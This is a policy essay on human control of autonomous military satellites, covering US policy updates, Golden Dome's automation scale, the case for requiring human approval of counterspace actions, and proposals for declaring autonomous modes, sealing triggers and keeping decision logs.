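In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the policy within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and it isn't publicly clear whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum doesn't mention satellites, but it calls for faster adoption of AI and also for systems that people can monitor and correct.

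CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the update cover command software as well as drones and munitions. A program that selects a target and assigns a weapon to it has made the decision that the directive is meant to control. This would matter in orbit, where one program might direct dozens of guard satellites that don't choose targets themselves.

Better definitions would also need people to apply them. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

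Congress may put part of the policy into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026). The Senate's defense bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, so Human Rights Watch's objection would apply to it too.

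### Golden Dome's sliding scale

On September 14, 2026, General Michael Guetlein, program manager of the Golden Dome missile shield, said that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation."

Gopalaswamy and Dant, who quote the statement and support the program, accept the reason for it. An interceptor in orbit can hit a rising missile only during the few minutes its engines burn, and a large attack would involve hundreds of launches, so nobody could approve each shot. But they object that Guetlein describes a slider without saying who moves it. Someone has to determine that the threat has accelerated, and an adversary might learn what triggers the change.

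A commander who raises a weapon's level of autonomy is in effect approving an engagement or pre-authorizing a class of shots. But if software raises it after counting a set number of launches, the last human decision was the designers' choice of that number, and an adversary could trigger the automatic mode by launching decoys. States could require a person to approve any increase in a weapon's autonomy, while letting software reduce it at any time.

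Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model because a radar detection can trigger a public warning there within seconds, under rules that people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. But the comparison understates the risk of Golden Dome, since a false warning sends people to shelters needlessly, while a false shot could destroy a rocket carrying another country's satellite or astronauts.

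A rule requiring human approval is useless if nobody knows who can give it. In December 2023, for example, drones flew over an air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and no one there had the authority to act.

### Talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear pledges

International talks haven't produced a rule on whether a human must authorize a satellite's counterspace actions. Countries in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons haven't even agreed on a definition of such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A treaty on lethal weapons might not cover counterspace weapons, since a satellite that destroys another satellite normally kills nobody.

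Even close allies use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Oversight" could mean a veto or a yearly review, whereas "judgment over the use of force" suggests human involvement closer to the moment of firing. Members of a joint guard fleet would need to agree on one of these standards.

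The General Assembly's general resolution on military AI doesn't require human approval of particular actions, and its other one covers only nuclear command systems.

Some nuclear-armed states have nevertheless made commitments on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements with no means of verification.

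They can also lose support at home. A framework issued alongside Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred American agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", and its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The United States hasn't necessarily dropped its commitment, which also appears in other policy documents and could be covered in the classified annex that NSPM-11 calls for. The Senate bill would restore the ban more firmly by making it law.

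The nuclear pledges are a better precedent for space than the autonomous-weapons talks, because they cover one kind of decision with extreme consequences and don't need a definition of autonomy. But a state could honor them by keeping a person in charge of its missiles and still let software decide whether to blind a rival's early-warning satellites, which might make the rival think a nuclear attack was coming. Extending the pledges to cover such attacks would be a modest step.

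### The case for a rule about space

Suppose states went further and agreed that a named person must approve destroying another state's satellite, making contact with one without consent, or deliberately interfering with satellites used for missile warning or nuclear command. Each approval would name the target and be valid for a limited time. Evasive maneuvers would not need approval. The argument for this rule has five premises.

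1. These actions can do harm that nobody can reverse, or that a government could mistake for the start of a nuclear war.
2. Whether they are justified depends on facts that a satellite's sensors can't establish.
3. A person can usually learn more of those facts in time.
4. Existing rules don't already require a person to decide.
5. The rule would change what states do by enough to justify its cost.

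The first premise is hard to dispute, and the text of Directive 3000.09 supports the fourth as far as the United States is concerned.

On the second, *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes a similar case about ground combat, where software can match patterns but can't judge whether a child by a road is playing or planting a bomb. Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter environments" such as high altitude and the open ocean. Space resembles these environments in that radar can easily distinguish a satellite from empty sky, but determining the satellite's purpose is harder. The approach to ICEYE-X36 was visible for days, and its purpose remained unclear.

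A fair objection to the second and third premises together is that people couldn't read that purpose either. But an officer can do better than the satellite without knowing the purpose, because the officer may know that the two countries are at peace, that the other satellite made a harmless pass last month, or that its owner has reported a fault. An engineer could send some of this information to the satellite, but only for situations the engineer had foreseen. The third premise fails in sudden attacks at close range, which makes the whole argument weaker in those cases.

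Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise.

#### The side that waits may lose

Requiring human authorization would barely constrain an attacker, which chooses the date and can get every approval weeks beforehand. The defender would have to get approval during the attack. If only one side requires a person to approve defensive shots, it might lose its guard satellites before anyone can approve a response. Knowing this, it might be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

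The rule delays very little, which partly answers the objection. Evasive maneuvers are exempt, and retaliation can wait for a decision because its timing doesn't affect whether the first satellite survives. The rule delays only force that would stop an attack already under way, and an officer can approve a whole engagement as soon as an intruder comes within 10 km.

Automatic firing also risks wrongful shots. Suppose a state has 20 armed guard satellites, each encounters 20 suspicious approaches a year, and the software wrongly fires in one approach out of a thousand. The chance of at least one wrongful shot in a year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%, and the state should expect one every two and a half years. If it regards a wrongful shot as being as bad as losing a satellite, automatic firing is worthwhile only if it saves a satellite at least that often, and no state has yet suffered the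 kind of attack it would prevent.

If the error rate were one in 100,000, the chance of a wrongful shot would fall to 0.4% a year, and automatic firing would look much better. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, testers would need about 300,000 approaches without an error. Only simulations could supply that many, and they would test only the intruder behavior that their programmers had thought of.

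The objection still holds in one case, a surprise attack by a satellite that is already close. A state could reduce that risk by deciding how to respond when the satellite first approaches, or by spreading its work over many satellites so that no single loss is worth going to war over. Neither measure helps much when a state relies on a few irreplaceable early-warning satellites, and a mistaken shot would also be most dangerous where these satellites are involved.

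#### Approval in name only

Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The same thing could happen in space. If ten guard satellites request permission to fire from one officer at the same moment, each with a six-minute deadline, and a proper check takes two minutes, the officer can check only three requests in time. The other seven will lapse unless the officer approves them unread.

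A rule that only requires a human signature would let officers approve requests without judging them. A better rule would limit how many requests one person handles and make unanswered requests lapse. The military could also test its officers by mixing false requests with real ones. An officer who approves 15 of 20 false requests isn't contributing much judgment. A record of real decisions is less informative than this test because, if the software is usually right, an officer who approves everything will usually be right too.

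An attentive officer can also be wrong. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos had radio intercepts and reports from snipers and machine gunners that all supported the same conclusion. Ramos authorized the shots, which hit the wrong place and wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped, but still wants a person to make the decision.

An officer approving a shot in orbit should therefore see some evidence that didn't come from the software requesting the shot, such as tracking data from another network. Otherwise the officer is likely to repeat any mistake the software makes. Ramos also took responsibility over the radio immediately. Doing the same in orbit would be useful because a government that knows who approved a shot, and why, can explain it to a rival within minutes.

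#### Nobody outside can check

A rival can see that a satellite fired but not whether a person approved it. A state could therefore sign the agreement, let its guard satellites fire without human approval, and gain an advantage over states that complied. An observer could occasionally catch a violation, for example if a guard satellite fired at an unexpected intruder while out of reach of every ground station and relay. But the observer would have to know where all the relays were, and the state could claim that an officer had approved the engagement earlier. Logs might support or undermine that claim if the state later released accurate ones.

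This objection is strong against a treaty whose members would comply only if they could check on each other, but weaker against a rule that a state has its own reasons to follow. Governments generally want to decide for themselves when to start a war, and a commander has little to gain from a satellite that might start one without orders. The nuclear pledges rest on the same interest. A state could also enforce the rule on its own forces through law, training and hardware that won't fire without a code from the ground, none of which requires a foreign inspector.

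That interest is strongest for destroying satellites and interfering with missile warning, where an action nobody ordered could lead to war. It is much weaker for jamming and dazzling, which states already do often and can easily deny. An unverifiable promise to have a person approve every use of a jammer would probably not last long in a conflict.

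## Declaring autonomous control in advance and recording it afterwards

Outside observers can't tell whether a person approved a satellite's maneuver, but the operator can declare in advance what the satellite may do without a command, and record afterwards what it did and why. Companies have good reasons to do both, while armed forces have reasons to skip them or do them dishonestly. The value of military declarations and records therefore depends largely on how much of them a rival can check.

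### What a declaration should contain

Calling a satellite "autonomous" wouldn't help other operators much, because the word covers both a Starlink satellite that makes one small burn half a day before a conjunction and a guard satellite that moves away from anything that approaches it. Those operators need to know whether the satellite can maneuver without a command, what triggers a maneuver and how large it can be, whether autonomous control is on now, how to reach someone responsible, and what to do when near it.

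The table gives sample declarations for two imaginary satellites. Courier takes pictures from an altitude of 550 km and avoids collisions by itself. Hare is the guard satellite from the chase in geostationary orbit. In this example, its owner has since limited it to one automatic burn but has also given it a jammer that it may use without approval.

| Entry | Courier | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Can it maneuver without a command? | Yes, to avoid collisions | Yes |
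| Trigger | Probability of collision above 1 in 100,000 | An approach by another object |
| Allowed maneuver | One burn of up to 2 cm/s along its direction of flight, 6 to 12 hours before the closest approach | One burn of up to 2 m/s, never toward another satellite; then it coasts until a person decides |
| Is the mode on? | On; this entry expires at 18:00 UTC tomorrow | Assume that it is always on |
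| Contact | Duty controller, by phone at any hour; can switch the mode off within three hours | Military operations center, by phone at any hour |
| What others should do | Keep to your published path for the last 12 hours, or call first | Give notice of any burn within 100 km |

Another operator can calculate from Courier's entries that an avoidance burn will shift Courier along its track by at most about 2.6 km before the closest approach (3 × 0.02 m/s × 43,200 s). That operator also knows when the burn could happen, so it can finish its own planning earlier or call Courier's operator.

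In 2019, automatic avoidance was off on Starlink 44. From an entry on whether the mode is on, ESA could have known that the satellite would stay on its path unless a person commanded otherwise. The entry needs an expiry time because an outdated "off" is dangerous. After that time, other operators should assume that the mode is on.

Courier's contact entry includes the time needed to switch off autonomous control, because a controller who answers the phone at once is of little help if they can't reach the satellite before it fires its thrusters.

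### What Hare's declaration conceals

Every entry in Hare's declaration is true, but a rival would learn much less from it than Courier's neighbors learn from Courier's declaration. It omits the trigger (an object within 50 km closing at more than 0.5 m/s), the identity of the satellite Hare is guarding, and what Hare does if it loses contact with the ground. The assumption in "Assume that it is always on" may be false at any given moment, but this wording keeps a rival from learning when Hare can't react.

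The most serious omission is the jammer. Because the declaration covers only maneuvers, a reader could reasonably conclude that Hare's one automatic reaction is to move away. States could add an entry for automatic counterspace actions. Owners of unarmed guard satellites would readily write "none", so leaving the entry blank would reveal that Hare is armed. Hare's owner would have to admit to the jammer, lie about it, or persuade the other states to drop the entry. Persuading them is probably the easiest option, so a military declaration that all the major powers accept is likely to omit weapons.

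### Where to publish it

| Channel | What suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UN registration | Whether the satellite can act without a command; a contact | States seldom update it |
| License | Triggers, limits and who may change them | It misses military satellites and many foreign ones |
| Shared trajectory data | Whether the mode is on; the planned path | Some operators don't share any |
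| Military notice | Limits on a guard satellite's reactions | Other operators nearby may never see it |

Under the Registration Convention of 1975, states give the UN each satellite's launch date, basic orbit and general function, and they may add more information. The register includes military satellites, though states usually describe their functions in only a few words. States could add a phrase such as "may maneuver without a command", which would take little effort and would seldom need changing.

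Ormsbee wants operators to disclose how far they rely on autonomy, and wants the United States to enforce this through the launch and radio licenses that companies already need. Regulators can also ask for details that a company wouldn't publish. They might also request this information through a new American certification for space missions, although Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the certification could increase regulatory uncertainty instead of reducing it. None of these measures would cover the US military's own satellites.

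Whether a satellite may maneuver without a command can change from day to day, so shared trajectory data suits this status better than a license, which is too slow to update. Space-Track.org already has status entries for whether a satellite is active and whether it can maneuver, and could add a third for this. Other operators' software could read that entry together with the satellite's predicted path.

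For guard satellites, a private notice between armed forces is more realistic. In *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre favor direct military talks on autonomous systems. The side that deploys a system could explain what to expect from it, and the other side could ask questions, with less pressure to look strong than in public. Horowitz and Scharre concede that such talks are harder when trust is low.

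### Bernal's registered authority profile

Jesús Bernal Allende, a space lawyer and founder of IURUS Consulting, would make declarations legally binding. In an interview with Kratos about his book *CLA: Algorithmic Law for the Cosmos*, he proposes that every autonomous system in shared orbits have a "registered authority profile". The profile would list the system's priorities, level of autonomy, constraints, and the conditions under which people can override it. Any operator could look up the profile before an encounter.

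Suppose Courier and another satellite agree by radio that Courier will move. Under Bernal's proposal, the agreement binds Courier's operator if and only if Courier's profile allows it. Bernal expects this to keep operators honest. An operator that registers too little authority puts itself at a disadvantage, presumably because others can't rely on what its satellite agrees to, while one that registers too much may have to pay when a dispute arises.

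These incentives should work for companies whose satellites coordinate often, but they would barely affect Hare, which makes no agreements. The proposal's liability rule could also weaken the profiles. Bernal would hold an operator liable whenever its satellite acts outside its registered authority, even if the action was beneficial. A cautious lawyer would then register something like "may maneuver at any time to protect the mission", which could never be false and would give no useful information. A regulator would have to reject such entries.

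The required detail would vary. On his podcast, *Governance of the Future*, Bernal Allende describes a "Regulatory Cube" that sets requirements according to how much harm a failure could do and how little human supervision the system has. By that measure, an armed guard satellite beside a missile-warning satellite would face one of the fullest sets of requirements. He wants more transparency for systems with near-military functions, but states will resist it most for those systems. He would start with a coalition of willing participants instead of a comprehensive treaty, which could produce a useful registry of commercial satellites long before it includes any Hares.

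Bernal also argues for a registry by citing signal delays of more than 24 minutes, which don't occur near Earth. A registry is still justified there because operators of nearby satellites need to know what Courier will do, even if its controllers could have approved each burn.

Someone would have to run the registry, which Bernal calls IURUS, also the name of his consultancy. In Kratos' *How Is Space Law Adapting to Autonomous Missions?*, he warns that whoever controls the logging standard also controls what counts as evidence. The same concern applies to whoever decides what makes a profile valid.

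### Signals at sea

Ships have long signaled when they can't maneuver normally. The current collision regulations date from 1972 and took effect in 1977, according to Likumi.lv's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (1972). Under Nautical Know How's *Rule 27*, a vessel "not under command", which exceptional circumstances prevent from keeping clear of others, shows two red lights, one above the other. A vessel whose work restricts its movement, such as a cable layer, shows red, white and red. Most other vessels must then keep out of the way.

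The *Interactive 3D Viewer*, a guide to the regulations, explains that a dredger adds two red lights on the side where it is blocking the channel and two green lights on the clear side. Other crews don't need to understand dredging to know that they should pass on the green side. These lights show what the vessel can't do and where others should go, not who or what is steering. The last line of Courier's declaration has the same purpose.

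The guide also lists showing the two red lights after a routine breakdown that leaves the ship able to maneuver as a common mistake. Since the lights oblige other ships to give way, crews have some reason to use them too readily. Satellite operators would have the same temptation to declare autonomy if doing so gave their satellites priority.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has avoided this problem for autonomous ships. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* gives them no privilege over conventional ships and holds them to the same collision regulations. States have been able to apply the code voluntarily since July 1, 2026, and IMO plans for a mandatory version to start in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

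Under the code, a ship's operating plan must describe each mode of operation, including which functions are autonomous, who or what supervises them, and where the supervisors are. The operator must reassess the plan when the software changes. A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode, even from an office on shore. Courier's regulator would want similar information.

But the operator gives the description to the regulator. The code's chapters on operations and navigation require no light or radio signal to show nearby ships that software is steering. Even when a ship enters its emergency fallback state, the required notification goes to its own crew and remote operators.

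Software may look much further ahead than an officer would and make a turn that surprises a nearby ship. According to *MASS, the COLREGS, and Automation Transparency*, a summary of the researcher Porathe's work, he proposed marking an autonomous ship with an "A" on its tracking icon and a purple mast light at night, and having ships exchange planned routes.

The IMO's choice is defensible because an autonomous ship must follow the same rules as any other, so nearby ships can predict what it will do without knowing who or what is controlling it. Satellites have no common rules about which one gives way. Until they do, satellite operators have more reason than shipowners to declare how their software will behave.

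Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that an advanced draft of the code defines autonomous functions as ones that need no human intervention, yet also requires human oversight and control. It is therefore doubtful whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. A declaration that only used the word "autonomous" would have the same problem, but listing the triggers, the allowed maneuvers and the contact avoids it.

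### An agreement for warships, and perhaps for satellites

The shipping code excludes warships, but Horowitz and Scharre's report proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, mainly in the air and at sea. It was modeled mainly on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep encounters between their navies from escalating. States would agree on how their autonomous systems behave near one another, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult when something went wrong, possibly over a hotline.

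CNAS bases the proposal on the point that outsiders can observe a system's behavior but can't inspect its code. A state could therefore check whether another state follows a rule about behavior without knowing how that state's software works. Ideally, breaking the rules would also harm the state that broke them. The report's example is refusing to take prisoners, which encourages the enemy to fight to the end.

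Horowitz and Scharre were more doubtful about marking systems as autonomous with paint, lights or radio signals. Observers would have to take such a mark on trust, whereas they can see the missiles when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show them. Operators have also had accidents because they misunderstood their own automated systems, so a foreign observer would do worse. They warn that a signal others trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

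The idea has advanced slowly. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study whether such an agreement was feasible. At the project's workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. CNAS (2024) followed with proposals for American and Chinese uncrewed systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz still favors an agreement as a forum for sharing information about military systems "with machine-learning attributes".

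That scope would leave out Hare, which follows a fixed rule. For satellites, it would be better to cover any system that can act without a new command. An agreement alone wouldn't end incidents. The United States and China signed military agreements on avoiding incidents in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft have continued.

### What a declaration is worth if it can be false

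A rival can check some of Hare's entries. Trackers can see whether Hare burns toward another satellite or burns twice without a pause, and anyone can call the operations center to find out whether someone answers. But radar can't show whether autonomous mode was on or whether an officer ordered a particular burn.

That leaves room for excuses. Suppose Hound, the rival's satellite, passes within 1 km of Hare, and Hound's government blames the software. Before that statement, Hare's government thought an ordered approach and an automatic maneuver equally likely. If Hound's government would always blame the software when that was true, and would also blame it 80% of the time when it had ordered the approach, the statement raises the probability that the maneuver was automatic only from 50% to 56% (1/1.8). If fear of exposure reduced that 80% to 10%, the same statement would be much stronger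 evidence, raising the probability to 91% (1/1.1).

A declaration made months earlier can help even if the government that made it is dishonest. Suppose Hound's government had declared that Hound would never come within 20 km of another satellite without a command. After the 1 km pass, the government can't claim that the software worked as intended. Either someone ordered the approach, the software failed, or the declaration was false. If the government says the software failed, Hare's government can ask it to switch the mode off until engineers have fixed the fault. Few people will believe a government that refuses, or one whose satellites keep failing near the same kind of target.

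A state gains little legally by blaming the software for a maneuver, since it is responsible for the maneuver either way. The excuse is mainly useful for creating doubt during a crisis, which may be all the state needs.

A dishonest state could declare almost nothing to avoid being contradicted. But if most states published limits, a vague declaration would give other operators a reason to keep a greater distance from its satellites.

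Promises of restraint are also easier to believe than automatic threats. A rival can check every day whether Hare is following a promise never to burn toward another satellite, but it could test a claim that Hare will automatically destroy any intruder only by sending one. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that anyone would believe a state that claimed its leaders could not stop a system it had built from starting a war.

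A promise to coast after one burn might not hold once satellites were under fire. In the First World War, submarines could follow the existing rules for attacking merchant ships only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the rules collapsed. Such a promise would be most useful in peacetime and in the early stages of a crisis, when neither side wants a war.

#### Sealing the trigger

Publishing Hare's exact trigger would let a rival set it off deliberately, but keeping it secret lets Hare's owner invent a convenient trigger after an incident. The owner could avoid both problems by sealing the rule, which means writing it in a file with some random text and publishing only the file's hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. The random text prevents a rival from finding the trigger by trying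 every likely distance and speed.

After an incident, the owner could release the file, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the file already contained the rule before the incident. The owner would then need a new trigger, because the old one would be public. States would also have to limit each satellite to one sealed rule at a time. Otherwise an owner could seal ten rules and release whichever one fitted the events.

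The hash shows only that the rule existed. Checking whether Hare was following it requires the satellite's own records.

### What a decision record should contain

Many logs show that a thruster fired and little else. *Decisions without deciders*, published in The Space Review in August 2026, argues that logs should also show what the software considered. The essay is mostly about software that allocates communications and imagery in a crisis, but the records it recommends suit maneuvers well. They include the situation the software observed and its confidence in that observation, the options with their scores, and the model version in use. The essay's proposed contract terms add the authority the system claimed for acting.

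Suppose Hare's owner replaces its fixed rule with software that chooses among several responses. The record of a burn might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Observed situation and confidence | Object 29.7 km away, closing at 1.0 m/s, measured by Hare's radar alone; 60% confidence that the approach is deliberate | Whether the software had poor information |
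| Options and scores | Burn away, 0.55; coast and alert the ground, 0.52; point a camera at the object, 0.31 | Whether the choice was close |
| Model version | Version 3.1, installed nine days earlier | Whether an update changed the behavior |
| Authority claimed | Standing order signed in March, allowing one burn of up to 2 m/s | Whether anyone had permitted the burn |

The reviewer would see that Hare had permission to burn but chose to do so on weak evidence and by a small margin. The owner might then raise the score for alerting the ground, or require ground tracking before any burn. Without the scores, the record would show only that an object approached and Hare moved away, which would look reasonable.

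The essay rejects explanations that a second model writes afterwards, because they may be plausible without being true. Bernal draws a similar distinction, according to Kratos. He says it may be impossible to explain a complex model's choice in plain language, but the operator must always be able to reconstruct the inputs, the software version and what happened.

The records would need little storage. At 10 kilobytes each, records of all 207,152 avoidance maneuvers that Starlink satellites made in half a year would take up about 2 gigabytes. Operators should also record cases in which the software evaluated a burn but did not carry it out, since a failure to maneuver could also lead to a collision. Including these cases would take more space, but still not much.

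The satellite's owner may need these records before any foreign government does. The essay accepts that states sometimes keep their intentions ambiguous on purpose, but objects to ambiguity that the state itself can't resolve. If Hound's government asks why Hare moved and Hare's controllers don't know, they can't offer any reassurance.

### Who could inspect the records

The June essay in The Space Review proposes that a satellite out of contact should record each autonomous decision in a cryptographically secured log, which its chain of command can audit when the link returns. The log would help a military correct its own software, but it wouldn't satisfy Bernal's test that evidence be reviewed by someone with no stake in the outcome.

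The shipping code goes further by requiring ships to keep records detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, which regulators and accident investigators can ask for. But its minimum storage period of 30 days would be far too short for satellites. China took 155 days to complain about the first Starlink encounter, and a claim under the Liability Convention can take more than three years to decide. Five years would be safer.

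If two companies' satellites collide, the national regulators could exchange the records. Bernal would presume a decision invalid if its log is missing or corrupted, until the operator proves otherwise. A court could apply this rule to companies, which would give them a strong reason to protect their logs.

Disclosure is harder between rival armed forces. Hare's full log would reveal its radar's range, how accurately the radar measures speed, and what makes Hare react. An innocent government might refuse to release the log for those reasons, so a refusal wouldn't prove guilt.

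A small panel from countries that both sides accept could read the full logs in private and answer a few agreed questions, such as whether a person commanded the burn, whether the satellite stayed within its declared limits, and whether anyone had changed the software that week. The two militaries could also compare selected entries directly. American and Soviet naval officers did something similar under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, meeting every year to review encounters between their ships even when relations were poor.

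Either arrangement needs protection against forgery. If Hare's owner publishes a hash of the log each time Hare contacts the ground, the owner can't rewrite an entry after learning how badly an incident has gone. The owner could still enter false information from the start, for example by recording an approach it ordered as automatic. But the false entry would have to match foreign tracking data, the sealed rule and the declared limits, and the owner would have to prepare it before knowing what the other side had recorded.

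Inspectors would need the logs of both satellites. In the original chase, either log alone would show a satellite following its rule correctly. Inspectors would have to compare the two logs, with their clocks matched, to see that each satellite was reacting to the other.
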